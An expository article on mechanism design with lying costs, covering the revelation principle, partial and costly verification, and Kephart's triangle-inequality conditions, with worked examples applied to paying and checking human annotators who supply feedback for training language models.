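# Mechanism design with lying costs and the elicitation of human feedback for AI training

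## Mechanisms, truthful reports and human feedback

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to set rules so that people with private information bring about the outcome a designer wants. An auctioneer does not know how much the bidders would pay, and a town does not know how much each household values a new bridge. Both have to ask, and should expect people to shade their answers when the answers affect what they get or pay. The standard theory assumes that lying costs nothing. In practice, it often has a cost. A forgery takes money, an inspector may catch it, and many people dislike saying what they believe to be false. A smaller body of work includes these costs in its models.

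Companies that train AI systems face a similar problem. They pay people, usually called annotators, to judge a model's answers, and they train the model on those judgements. But they cannot see whether a judgement is what the annotator really thinks.

### A sale between two strangers

*Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007) gives a small example that illustrates most of the terms used here. A seller values an object at either $0 or $80, and a potential buyer values it at either $20 or $100. Each trader knows only their own value and thinks the other's two possible values are equally likely. A trader's private information is their *type*. A mediator asks both traders for their values, and each answer, true or false, is a *report*. A *mechanism* is a rule, fixed in advance, that turns the reports into an outcome (here, whether the object is sold) and *payments*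 (here, the price). The *choice function* is the outcome the designer wants for each combination of types. Suppose the mediator wants a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does, which happens in three of the four combinations.

The obvious mechanism sets the price halfway between the seller's report and the buyer's. Reports of 0 and 100 give a price of 50, reports of 0 and 20 give 10, reports of 80 and 100 give 90, and reports of 80 and 20 give no sale. A seller whose object is worth 0 and who expects an honest buyer earns 10 or 50 with equal chance by reporting truthfully, an average of 30. Claiming 80 earns the seller 90 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 45, so the seller lies.

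A *strategy* is a rule for what a person will report for each type they might have. Strategies form a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* when each person's report, for every type, is the best they can do on average given the others' strategies and their own beliefs about the others' types. It is not an equilibrium here for both traders to be honest, but it is one for the seller always to claim 80 and the buyer to tell the truth. A buyer who values the object at 100 then pays 90 and gains 10, whereas a lie would lose the sale. In the mirror-image equilibrium, the buyer always claims 20 and the seller is honest.

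A *dominant strategy* must meet a stricter standard, because it has to be best whatever the others report. Honesty is dominant for a seller whose object is worth 80, because lying could only lead to a sale at 50 or 10. The seller with a worthless object has no dominant strategy. This seller earns 90 instead of 50 by lying if the buyer reports 100, but loses a profit of 10 by lying if the buyer reports 20. Economists call a rule *strategyproof* when honesty is dominant for everyone.

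### The revelation principle

A seller could run this sale in many ways, such as sealed bids, rounds of haggling or a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The revelation principle makes it unnecessary to examine each one, because some *truthful mechanism* can achieve anything that any mechanism can achieve in equilibrium. A truthful mechanism asks people for their types directly, and reporting the truth is each person's best choice if the others do too. Allan Gibbard gave the first version of the principle in 1973, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), and several economists independently extended it to Bayesian Nash equilibrium by the end of that decade.

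The proof is short. Take any mechanism and any equilibrium of it. Write $m_i(t_i)$ for the message that person $i$ sends when their type is $t_i$, and $h$ for the rule that turns messages into outcomes and payments. Now build a new mechanism that asks for types and applies

$$h^*(t_1', \dots, t_n') = h\big(m_1(t_1'), \dots, m_n(t_n')\big).$$

In other words, the designer plays each person's old strategy for them. If the others are honest, a person of type $t$ who reports $t'$ gets exactly what the message $m_i(t')$ would have got them in the old mechanism. But $m_i(t)$ was already their best message, so for every $t'$

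$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(h(m_i(t), m_{-i}),\, t)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[u_i(h(m_i(t'), m_{-i}),\, t)\big],$$

where $u_i$ is the person's payoff and $m_{-i}$ stands for the messages of everyone else. Truth is therefore a best reply, and the outcome is the old one. As Myerson puts the intuition, nobody in equilibrium can gain by lying to himself.

In the example, the mediator uses the equilibrium in which the seller always claims 80, so it enters "80" for the seller whatever the seller says. The result is a posted price of 90, with a sale whenever the buyer reports 100. Neither party can then gain by lying, whatever the other reports, so honesty is a dominant strategy for both.

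The revelation principle helps the designer find the best mechanism. The seller at 0 and the buyer at 100 are *eager*, and the other two types are *reluctant*. Myerson considers plans that treat the two sides alike. Two eager traders always deal at 50, two reluctant ones never deal, and an eager trader who meets a reluctant one deals with probability $q$ and keeps a profit of $y$. An eager trader earns $\tfrac12 qy + \tfrac12 \cdot 50$ by being honest and $\tfrac12 q(100 - y)$ by pretending to be reluctant, so honesty is a best reply only if $q \le 25/(50 - y)$. Reluctant traders walk away if $y$ exceeds 20. The mediator therefore does best with $y = 20$ and $q = 5/6$, and one time in twelve a sale that would have benefited both does not happen. The original choice function needs $q = 1$, hence $y \ge 25$, which the reluctant traders will not accept. By the revelation principle, these limits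 hold for every voluntary procedure, including ones that nobody has thought of.

The inequality compares only outcomes, so the proof implicitly assumes that a person of type $t$ can report $t'$ and incurs no extra cost by doing so. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) makes the first part of this assumption explicit by limiting the principle to cases where any type can report any other. Kephart (2017), in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, treats the general case with a *reporting cost* $c(t, r)$, the cost to a person of type $t$ of sending report $r$. Standard theory is the special case in which $c$ is zero everywhere. With positive costs, sending the old message $m_i(t')$ and reporting $t'$ may differ in cost, and the inequality no longer carries over from one mechanism to the other. The principle can then fail,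 and Kephart and Conitzer (2021), under the same title, determine when it still holds.

A second limit, unrelated to costs, is that the principle guarantees the truthful mechanism one good equilibrium but does not rule out bad ones. In an example from Whitmeyer (2026), *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, two people each have a private type, 0 or 1, and each reports a type. Each gets a payoff of 0 if both tell the truth or both lie, and −1 if only one of them lies, so both telling the truth and both lying are equilibria. Whitmeyer removes the bad equilibria by giving each person a third message with suitable payoffs, which is impossible in a mechanism that asks only for types. Whitmeyer proves that restricting attention to truthful mechanisms is harmless in every environment only if the designer assumes that people will play the equilibrium the designer likes best. The stricter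 requirement that every equilibrium of the mechanism give the desired outcome is called *full implementation*.

Whitmeyer shows that if the designer can set payments freely, types are independent, and each person's payoff depends only on their own type, a truthful mechanism can come as close as one likes to the payoff from any equilibrium of any mechanism. Honesty is the truthful mechanism's only equilibrium. This result does not apply directly to annotation, where types are not independent because two people who read the same answer form related opinions of it.

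### How human judgements train a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. This gives it knowledge and fluency, but no particular tendency to be helpful or safe. The training that follows is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes it in three stages.

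First, people write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate the answers. Writing answers is slow and expensive, and for qualities like tone or safety there may be no single right answer. Most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better.

So in the second stage annotators compare. In one example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, the prompt asks about the president of South Africa. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the annotator prefers that one. The developer then assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden quality score $r(x, y)$, and that the chance of an annotator preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

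$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring response has a 73 percent chance when the gap is 1 and an 88 percent chance when it is 2. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so comparisons can reveal only differences in quality. The *reward model* is a second network, usually a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The developer adjusts it to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under the formula.

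In the third stage, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the first-stage version, since a model that optimises hard against an imperfect score tends to produce answers that score well but read badly. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, fits the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model, but keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption.

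Under the same formula, random false labels shrink the estimated gap between two answers. Suppose the true gap is 2 and one label in five is flipped at random. The better answer then wins about 73 percent of comparisons instead of 88, and the fitted gap falls to about 1. If the flips all lean the same way, the reward model can score the worse answer higher. The usual statistical correction, as Liu and colleagues present it, gives each annotator a reliability parameter that multiplies the gap. This handles carelessness reasonably well but does not model motives, and an annotator who misreports on purpose will not generally produce the same pattern of labels as an honest but careless one.

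Besides comparing answers, annotators give numerical ratings, and experts write example answers in their own fields. Developers also use rubrics, which list the criteria a good answer must meet, so that a person or another model can mark an answer point by point.

AI systems now do a good part of the grading. In Constitutional AI, a model picks the better of two answers using a short list of written principles, and its choices replace human ones in training the reward model. Liu and colleagues report that AI feedback can match human feedback on summarisation and dialogue at much lower cost. In mathematics and programming, automatic checkers can often mark an answer right or wrong without an annotator. People still write the demonstrations and judge matters that no program can check, such as helpfulness and tone. Many systems also keep some human labels to anchor the AI grader, and human evaluation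 is still the standard for judging finished models, though many benchmarks now rely partly or wholly on AI judges. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) points out that handing the labelling to a model replaces one drawback with another, because the preferences then come from the developer's principles or the grader's own training. The accuracy of the remaining human labels probably matters more as a result, because if a few thousand of them are used to correct the bias in millions of AI labels, each false one has a wider effect than before.

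### The annotator as a player in a mechanism

Rawat argues that developers elicit feedback through a mechanism, whether or not they think of it that way, and that labelers may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated. The terms of mechanism design mostly carry over directly. A labeler's type is their considered judgement of a response, and the report is the label they submit. The outcome is a payment and, later, a model slightly different from the one the developer would otherwise have had. The choice function gives the model the developer would train if every label were sincere.

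Myerson's example fits annotation less well in one respect. His traders already know their values, whereas an annotator has to read two long answers, and perhaps check some facts, before forming a judgement to report. Someone who clicks without reading has not exactly lied. Economists call the problem of getting people to make an effort that nobody can observe *moral hazard*, and any payment rule for annotators has to address it as well as honesty.

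The other difficulty is deciding what counts as a truthful report. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible roles for annotators: extending the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, giving evidence about some fact or about what a community thinks, and exercising authority as representatives of the public. The sincere report depends on the role. An annotator who personally finds a joke harmless, but knows that the company would not, should label it harmful in the first role and harmless in the third. Enforcement also depends on the role. Testing annotators against answers that the designers wrote makes sense in the first role but would punish honest disagreement in the third.

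A false label takes no more physical effort than a true one, since either is just a click. If lying had no other cost, the standard theory would apply, and where no truthful payment rule gets the developer what they want, no cleverer interface would either. Any lying cost has to come from checks and lost pay, from the work of making a false label look plausible, or from the annotator's own conscience. Can a developer deter misreporting this way without also punishing honest people who happen to disagree? And do theorems about calculating players, who know their own types and play equilibrium strategies, hold for people who label text for a living?

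## What makes a false report costly

A person who takes part in a mechanism gets an outcome and a payment, and may bear a cost for the report that led to them. Kephart and Conitzer (2015), in *Complexity of Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, put the three together. If a person of type $t$ sends report $r$, and the mechanism responds with outcome $o$ and payment $p$, the person's utility is

$$u = v(t, o) + p - c(t, r),$$

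where $v(t, o)$ is what the outcome is worth to them and $p$ is negative if they have to pay.

In their example, an insurer wants to cover safe drivers and turn away risky ones, so it asks applicants to take a driving test. A safe driver values the insurance at 12 and can score "good" without effort. A risky driver values it at 20 but would need 15 units of effort to get the same score, whether by preparing hard or by bribing the examiner. Suppose the insurer charges 6 and covers anyone who scores "good". The safe driver gains 12 − 6 = 6. The risky driver would get 20 − 6 − 15 = −1, and so stays away. A charge alone could not separate the two, since any price high enough to put off the risky driver would also put off the safe one. The reporting cost separates them because it depends on the truth as well as on the report, while a fee depends only on the report.

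### Work, penalties and conscience

The costs of lying come from work, penalties and conscience. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) gives an example of each: a manager who spends time doctoring the accounts, a taxpayer who risks an audit and a fine, and people in experiments who avoid lying even when the message itself is free.

A liar bears the cost of falsifying a report whether or not the lie succeeds, and the cost is usually higher the further the report is from the truth. Kephart mentions minors who buy fake driving licences and consumers who use tricks to raise their credit scores. Li and Qiu (2023), in *Mechanism Design under Costly Signaling*, add applicants for public housing, who can show their real finances at no cost or put effort into making their income look lower. In Li and Qiu's numerical example, people can claim anything up to their true type at no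 cost, and claiming more costs half the square of the exaggeration. Claiming 1 therefore costs ½ for someone of type 0 and ⅛ for someone of type ½.

An expected penalty is the chance of detection times the loss, so a 5 percent chance of losing $200 costs $10 on average. The chance may depend on both the truth and the report, since some lies are easier to spot than others. Caragiannis, Elkind and colleagues study this case in *Mechanism Design* and call it probabilistic verification. Here, a fine or a lost bonus counts as part of $c$. It could equally well go into the payment $p$, because the designer sets it, as long as it is counted only once.

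Lying aversion depends on whether a person believes their own report, while a penalty depends on what a checker finds. An annotator who misreads an answer and sincerely mislabels it has no lie to feel guilty about, but may fail a check. Another who lies and happens to match the answer key passes the check, but may still feel guilty. A developer can raise penalties directly, and can make falsifying harder by asking for written reasons, though honest annotators then have to write them too. It has much less control over lying aversion, which experiments have found to vary a great deal between people.

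### Lies that are impossible

Kartik multiplies the cost of lying by a number $k$ that measures its intensity. When $k = 0$, messages are what economists call *cheap talk*, which anyone can send at no cost. As $k$ grows without limit, lying becomes impossible. Much of the earlier theory allowed only these two extremes.

Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, let the set of messages a person can send depend on that person's true type. This is *partial verification*. In the language of costs, a false report that is on the person's list costs nothing, and one that is not on it costs infinitely much. Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, restates their example with three types, which has these reporting costs:

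| True type | Reports 1 | Reports 2 | Reports 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | ∞ |
| 2 | ∞ | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | ∞ | ∞ | 0 |

Type 1 may be able to pass as type 2, and type 2 as type 3, even though type 1 cannot pass as type 3. Green and Laffont worked out for which patterns of this kind the revelation principle still holds.

Such limits arise when a report needs evidence behind it. Anyone can claim to have $20 in their pocket, but as Strausz points out, a person with only $10 cannot produce it. In Kephart's example, a trader in an online marketplace can pretend to have arrived later than they did, but not earlier. In these cases a lie is either impossible or costless, so the size of the reward does not matter. When a lie is possible but costly, a large enough reward can outweigh the cost.

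In annotation, very few false reports are impossible. An annotator comparing two answers can select either one, regardless of which they think is better. The closest thing to an impossible false report occurs in tasks whose results a program can test, because someone who cannot program cannot submit working code without help. AI coding tools now provide that help cheaply, so a lying cost that was once close to infinite is now small.

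### Paying to check

Other economic models put the cost on checking a report. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, wanted to explain why firms often borrow by promising a fixed sum, even though lender and firm could share the risk better if the repayment depended on what the project earned. In the model, only the firm knows the project's earnings unless someone pays for an audit, which reveals the exact figure. Without an audit, the firm would always claim whichever result let it pay least, so the repayment has to be the same for every unaudited result.

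Suppose a firm owes $100 and its project earns only $60. It declares bankruptcy, an audit costs $5, and the lender takes $50. A firm that earned $200 has no reason to declare bankruptcy, because the audit would reveal the money. Under Townsend's assumptions, the best contracts require an audit only when results are poor. Insurance with a deductible works the same way. The customer bears small losses without making a claim, and the insurer investigates larger ones. Townsend also shows that auditing at random can be better for both sides than a fixed rule about when to audit.

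In the formal model the firm pays for the audit, though Townsend notes that the contract can shift this cost to the other party. Either way, somebody pays for an audit even when the firm honestly reports a bad result. In a model with reporting costs, by contrast, usually only liars bear them.

*Optimal Contracts Under Costly State Falsification* reverses Townsend's set-up. The other party sees the result without an audit, but the person who owes the money can falsify it at a cost. For a broad class of such costs, the best contract that leaves no reason to falsify takes a fixed payment when results are poor. Above some point, the payment rises with the result, but by less than a dollar for each extra dollar. For example, if hiding a dollar always costs 30 cents, the contract can take up to 30 cents of each extra dollar before hiding it becomes worthwhile. In Townsend's model, the contract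 could take nothing extra without an audit.

Annotation can involve both kinds of cost. A developer that pays an expert to recheck a sample of labels bears a verification cost like the one in Townsend's model. If annotators lose money when their labels fail the recheck, rechecking also creates a reporting cost for them, in the form of an expected penalty.

### The effort of forming a judgement

Kephart assumes that reporting one's true type is free, so $c(t, t) = 0$. This is reasonable for a driver who already knows how well they drive, but an annotator has to read the material before they can report honestly, so an honest report takes more effort than a false one.

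Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, gives a related, extreme example. If there are two possible states of the world, and the truthful message is very costly to send in either one, there is no reason to expect honesty. But an annotator's effort is a cost of finding out $t$, incurred before they choose a label, so it does not belong in $c(t, r)$. The annotator first decides whether to read and then what to report, and a model with only reporting costs leaves out the first decision.

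### Lying and deceiving

Only some bad labels are lies, and bad labels differ in their cost to the annotator and their effect on the developer's beliefs. Sobel distinguishes lying from deceiving. A message is a lie if it has an accepted meaning that the sender believes to be false, regardless of how the audience interprets it. A message with no accepted meaning is neither true nor a lie.

Deception depends on the audience's beliefs. Write $\mu(\cdot \mid m)$ for the probabilities that the receiver assigns to the possible truths after hearing message $m$. When the truth is $t$, Sobel calls $m$ deceptive if the sender could have sent another message $n$, after which the receiver would think $t$ possible, such that

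$$\mu(\cdot \mid m) = \lambda\,\mu(\cdot \mid n) + (1 - \lambda)\,\rho, \qquad 0 \le \lambda < 1,$$

where $\rho$ is a set of beliefs that rules out the truth. In other words, the beliefs after $m$ are the beliefs after $n$ diluted with something certainly wrong. Suppose an annotator prefers answer B. A label of "B" would make the developer 80 percent sure of this, and a label of "A" only 20 percent sure. Choosing "A" is then deceptive, with $\lambda = ¼$.

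A lie does not always deceive. If everyone knows that letters of recommendation exaggerate, and readers discount them correctly, the letters contain lies but mislead nobody. Sobel mentions the term "puffery" for this. A true statement can deceive if it leaves out something the speaker could have disclosed. Nobody can deceive a receiver who ignores every message, so an annotator who lies does not deceive a developer who throws away the annotator's labels.

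### Five annotators

Suppose a developer pays annotators a fixed sum for each comparison, and its instructions define the label "A" to mean "I compared these answers and judged A to be better". What counts as better depends on which of Coyne's three roles the annotator has.

A label implies that the annotator compared the two answers, so a random click is a lie even when it happens to pick the better one. If the label meant only that one answer is better, the same click would be a guess, because the annotator does not believe it to be false. Clicking at random is probably easier on the conscience than misreporting a judgment, since the annotator has formed no judgment to misreport. It also saves the whole effort of reading, and a check with two possible answers catches it only half the time.

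Pasting in an AI's answer is harder to classify, because the answer may be correct and may even match what the annotator would have written. The lie is about its source, and there is no lie if the instructions allow AI help. The annotator saves most of the effort, though it still takes a little time to copy the answer and perhaps reword it to avoid detection. Answers from a good AI model will pass most accuracy checks, so the expected penalty comes mainly from any checks on their source. The developer mistakes the answer for independent human evidence. If the developer already uses a similar model as a grader, it is partly counting the same judgment twice.

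An annotator who wants to steer the model may find response A slightly better but report "much better", hoping that the trained model will move further in the direction they like. Such an annotator has usually read the responses, so exaggerating saves no effort and the whole gain comes through $v$, the value of the outcome. The report is a lie if the instructions define "much better" with examples, because the label then has an accepted meaning and the annotator knows that it is false. If the instructions leave the phrase vague, there may be no fact to misstate, which lowers the lying cost and also makes a penalty hard to justify. The labels are puffery if all annotators exaggerate by the same amount and the developer corrects for it.

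Choosing the worse answer on purpose is the plainest lie of the five. It saves no effort, since the annotator has to work out which answer is better in order to avoid it. An annotator who judges well and always does this will fail every check with a known answer, while a random clicker will fail half. A more careful saboteur would answer honestly on items that look like checks and lie on the rest. If the developer knew that someone always chose the worse answer, it could flip the labels and learn as much as from an honest annotator. The labels would still be lies, but they would no longer deceive the developer. A random clicker's labels can't be corrected this way, because they contain no information about which answer is better.

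Finally, some annotators read both answers carefully and have no preference. If there are only two buttons, either click is false by the instructions, but they have no honest alternative. A developer that takes labels literally is not deceived in Sobel's sense, because no available label could have led it to think indifference possible. The annotators lose little by clicking and save no reading, though they avoid the trouble of querying the task. A "no preference" button makes an honest report possible, but it also gives people who have not read anything a safe answer that is difficult to prove false.

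### When a false report saves more than it costs

The net cost of misreporting is what the false report costs minus the effort it saves:

$$\text{net cost} = \text{falsifying work} + \text{expected penalty} + \text{lying aversion} - \text{effort saved}.$$

In an invented example, a comparison pays $1.50 and takes five minutes of careful reading. The annotator values their time at $12 an hour, so the reading costs them $1.00. The developer checks one item in twenty against a known answer, and the annotator loses $10 for each failed check. They would give up 30 cents a label to avoid lying, and they pass every check when they read carefully.

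A random click fails half of the checks, so its expected penalty is 1/20 × 1/2 × $10 = $0.25. Lying aversion raises the cost to 55 cents, but clicking randomly saves a dollar, so the net cost is −45 cents and misreporting pays. The honest annotator nets 50 cents on the task, and the random clicker nets 95. Suppose also that a pasted AI answer takes half a minute to prepare and fails one check in ten, while an annotator who deliberately picks the worse answer fails every check.

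| Behaviour | Falsifying work | Expected penalty | Lying aversion | Effort saved | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | $0 | $0.25 | $0.30 | $1.00 | −$0.45 |
| Pastes an AI's answer | $0.10 | $0.05 | $0.30 | $1.00 | −$0.55 |
| Picks the worse answer | $0 | $0.50 | $0.30 | $0 | $0.80 |

The same checks and conscience deter sabotage unless it is worth more than 80 cents a label to the saboteur, but they do not deter laziness. Raising the penalty for a failed check from $10 to $30 would make random clicking unprofitable, but pasting would still leave the annotator 45 cents better off. If careful annotators also failed one check in ten, they would be penalized as often as those who paste, so no increase in the penalty could make pasting less attractive than reading. Shortening the task would be more effective. If a comparison took two minutes, the value of the effort saved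 would fall to 40 cents, and both shortcuts would cost slightly more than they saved, even under the original $10 penalty.

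## When costly reports break the revelation principle

Under the revelation principle, a designer can ignore every mechanism in which people lie. This can be a mistake when lying is costly. Some rules select the people the designer wants only because those people lie and the others find lying too costly.

### A crate of produce

Kephart gives the smallest possible example. A buyer is considering a crate of produce, which may be fresh, decent or rotten. The seller knows which it is, but the buyer sees only how the produce looks. The seller can change its looks with dyes and scents, at these costs:

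| The crate is | To look fresh | To look decent | To look rotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decent | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotten | 30 | 10 | 0 |

A sale is worth 20 to the seller, whatever is in the crate. The buyer wants fresh and decent crates but not rotten ones.

Suppose the buyer accepts every crate that does not look rotten. A seller with a rotten crate can then spend 10 to make it look decent, gain 20 from the sale and come out 10 ahead. The buyer does better to accept only crates that look fresh. A seller with a decent crate will spend 10 to make it look fresh and still come out 10 ahead, but making a rotten crate look fresh costs 30, more than the sale is worth. The buyer therefore gets every fresh and decent crate and no rotten ones, though all the decent crates have been made to look fresh.

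No truthful rule without payments does as well. To do so, it would have to accept crates that look decent, since untampered decent crates look that way, and sellers would then disguise rotten crates as decent. The only truthful yes-or-no rules in this example are to accept everything and to reject everything. A buyer who randomizes can do a little better by always accepting crates that look fresh, accepting those that look decent half the time, and never accepting those that look rotten. No seller then gains from disguising a crate, but the buyer loses half of the decent ones.

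Payments solve the problem here. Suppose the buyer accepts crates that look fresh or decent, and pays 10 to anyone who presents a crate that looks rotten. A seller with a rotten crate gets 10 for admitting it and would get 20 − 10 = 10 by making it look decent, so disguising it brings no gain. A seller with a decent crate gets 20 from an honest sale and only 10 from passing it off as rotten. The buyer could instead charge a fee of 10 for accepting a crate that looks decent. The seller of a decent crate then nets 10, the same as from disguising it as fresh, and the seller of a rotten one nets 20 − 10 − 10 = 0 from making it look decent. The buyer collects the 10 that the seller would otherwise spend on dye.

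The fee is probably the more practical of the two. In the model, the contents of the crate are fixed, but a buyer who paid for rotten produce would soon receive more of it. Similarly, a developer that paid annotators to admit they had not read an answer would end up with more unread answers.

### When payments cannot help

In this example a sale is worth the same to every seller. Suppose instead that it is worth 15 to a seller with a fresh or decent crate, who could find another customer, and 28 to a seller with a rotten crate, who could not. Accepting only crates that look fresh still works without payments, because a seller gains 15 − 10 = 5 by disguising a decent crate but loses 30 − 28 = 2 by disguising a rotten one.

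Now no truthful rule works, even with payments. Let $d$ be the payment that comes with the sale of a crate that looks decent, and $r$ the payment for a crate that looks rotten and goes unsold. Either can be negative. The seller of a rotten crate is honest only if

$$r \ge 28 + d - 10 = d + 18.$$

It costs nothing to make a decent crate look rotten, so the seller of a decent crate is honest only if

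$$15 + d \ge r.$$

No payment can be at least $d + 18$ and at most $d + 15$. A reward large enough to keep the rotten sellers honest would also tempt the decent sellers to claim it.

With the same table of costs, the revelation principle can hold for one set of values and fail for another. Kephart's main theorems establish, from the costs alone, when it holds for every set of values and every choice function, so a single counterexample is enough to make it fail. The proof of failure constructs a counterexample in the same way as the example above. Each type in a cycle must prefer honesty to posing as the next type, and when these inequalities are added, the payments cancel and leave a contradiction.

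### Four exact conditions

Kephart considers one person at a time, holding everyone else's reports fixed. Suppose a designer has a mechanism in which some types lie, and wants a truthful one with the same outcomes. The principle has four versions, each with its own condition, depending on whether the designer can change the payment each type receives and whether the designer can change how well off each type ends up. In the table, $a$ and $b$ are any two different types, $x$ is any report, and honest reports are free.

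| | Utilities may change | Utilities must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Payments may change** | $c(a,x) \le c(a,b) + c(b,x)$, or no chain of possible misreports leads from $b$ to $a$ | $c(a,x) \le c(a,b) + c(b,x)$ |
| **Payments must stay the same** | If $c(b,x)$ is finite, then $c(a,b) \ge c(a,x)$ | Every cost is 0 or infinite, and if $c(a,b) = 0$ and $c(b,x) = 0$, then $c(a,x) = 0$ |

Both conditions in the top row contain the *triangle inequality*. In geometry, this means that going directly from $a$ to $x$ is never longer than going through $b$. The produce example violates it, because making a rotten crate look fresh costs 30, while the steps from rotten to decent and from decent to fresh cost only 10 each.

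The bottom row, which includes the case of no payments, has much stricter conditions. If every lie is possible at some finite cost, the condition on the left must hold for $b$ and $x$ in either order, so all of a given type's lies must have the same cost. The condition on the right comes from Green and Laffont, who called it the nested range condition. It requires that if $a$ can pass as $b$, and $b$ can pass as $x$, then $a$ can pass as $x$.

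Their three-type example, described earlier, breaks this condition because type 1 cannot pass as type 3. In Strausz's numerical version, there are two outcomes, and every type gains 5 from the better one. The designer wants types 2 and 3 to get it and type 1 not to. Giving the better outcome only to people who report "3" achieves this, because type 2 can falsely report "3" but type 1 cannot. A truthful rule without payments fails because it would have to give the better outcome to anyone who reports "2", and type 1 would then claim to be type 2.

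Payments fix the problem in this example, whatever the values. Paying type 1 an extra 5 for honesty removes the temptation to lie, and no other type can claim to be type 1 to collect the money. When people can exaggerate but cannot understate, a designer who can use payments freely can always make honesty worthwhile, which is the point of the clause about chains in the table's top left cell.

Yu had already found the equivalent condition in 2011 for partial verification, where every lie is either free or impossible. With payments, the revelation principle holds if and only if any types that can all reach one another through chains of misreports have exactly the same set of reports available to them.

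### Paying less for one report or more for another

The triangle inequality comes from an attempt to repair a mechanism. Suppose only type $b$ lies, by reporting $x$. The designer wants to give $b$ the same outcome for honestly reporting $b$, but another type $a$ might then claim to be $b$.

The designer can reduce the payment that goes with the report $b$. Type $b$ used to spend $c(b,x)$ on the lie, so the designer can take away exactly that much and leave $b$ as well off as before. Type $a$ could already have had this outcome by reporting $x$, and chose not to. Reporting $b$ now brings $a$ the same outcome with $c(b,x)$ less money, but saves $c(a,x) - c(a,b)$ in lying costs. Type $a$ is sure to stay honest if the saving is no larger than the loss:

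$$c(a,x) - c(a,b) \le c(b,x).$$

This is the triangle inequality with one term moved to the other side. The fee of 10 for decent crates is a repair of this kind. It happened to work even though the inequality fails there, because the old lie would have left the seller of a rotten crate 10 worse off.

The other repair is to pay $a$ more for reporting honestly. Other types may then be tempted to claim to be $a$, so they must also be paid more for honesty, as may the types that can pose as them. This works as long as the chain of raises never reaches $b$. If it does, the designer has to pay more for reporting $b$, which again tempts $a$ to report $b$.

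Kephart's example of a city with four food banks illustrates both repairs. Each district has its own food bank, and residents can "misreport" by travelling to another one. Going from North to West costs 2, as does going from West to South, but going directly from North to South costs 8, so the triangle inequality fails. Nobody from the other districts can get to North. If the city can pay people any amount, it pays North's residents 6 for using their own food bank, and everyone gets the food the city most wants them to have, for a total score of 40.

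If the city requires that all residents end up equally well off, it can no longer pay North as much, and the best truthful plan scores 30. A plan that scores 35 puts the food meant for West's residents in South and lets them travel to collect it. North's residents like the same food and would take it if it were in West, but South is too far for them.

Another way of arranging the inequality makes its meaning clearer:

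$$c(a,x) - c(b,x) \le c(a,b).$$

The left side is how much more it costs $a$ than $b$ to report $x$. The right side is the same difference for reporting $b$, which equals $a$'s cost because $b$ reports it for free. So the inequality holds when no report separates the two types better than $b$'s own honest report does. Looking decent costs the seller of a rotten crate 10 more than it costs the seller of a decent one, and looking fresh costs 20 more. When the sale was worth 13 more to the seller of the rotten crate, the gap of 20 was enough to separate the two sellers, but the gap of 10 was not.

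The same comparison explains the limits of the driving test described earlier. Insurance is worth 8 more to the risky driver than to the safe one, and the risky driver must spend 15 to score "good" and 30 to score "perfect". Kephart and Conitzer note that no mechanism can separate the two drivers, even with payments, if a "good" score costs the safe driver more than 7 and a "perfect" score more than 22. The risky driver's extra cost is then below 8 for both scores.

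### Fixed, linear and quadratic lying costs

Suppose that reports are points on a scale, such as ratings from 1 to 7, and that the cost of a lie depends only on how many steps it is from the truth. Whether the triangle inequality holds then depends on how the cost grows with the number of steps.

| Cost of a lie of $n$ steps | One two-step lie | Two one-step lies | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
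| Fixed: $k$ | $k$ | $2k$ | Holds with room to spare |
| Linear: $kn$ | $2k$ | $2k$ | Holds exactly |
| Quadratic: $kn^2$ | $4k$ | $2k$ | Fails |

Suppose a developer wants to distinguish between two annotators, one who thinks an answer deserves a 4 and one who thinks it deserves a 5. If both report 5, the lie costs the first annotator $k$ and the second nothing, whichever row of the table applies. If both report 6, a fixed cost is $k$ for each of them, so the difference disappears. With a linear cost, the difference is still $k$. With a quadratic cost, the first annotator incurs $4k$ and the second $k$, a difference of $3k$, which rises to $5k$ if both report 7. Under quadratic costs, therefore, a developer can sometimes separate people better by setting a standard that honest reports do not meet and letting the right people exaggerate, although exaggerating takes effort or causes them discomfort.

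More generally, the inequality holds if each further step of a lie adds no more to its cost than the step before. It fails if each further step adds more. A mixture of the two can go either way. If people pay $F$ for lying at all, plus $kn^2$ for a lie of $n$ steps, then splitting a lie into parts of $m$ and $n$ steps gives the condition

$$F + k(m+n)^2 \le 2F + km^2 + kn^2, \quad\text{or}\quad F \ge 2kmn.$$

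On a seven-point scale, the hardest case is a six-step lie split into two lies of three steps, so the inequality holds in every case if $F$ is at least $18k$. A developer can make a penalty fixed by deducting the same amount for every failed check. Experiments are needed to find how people's aversion to lying varies with the size of the lie.

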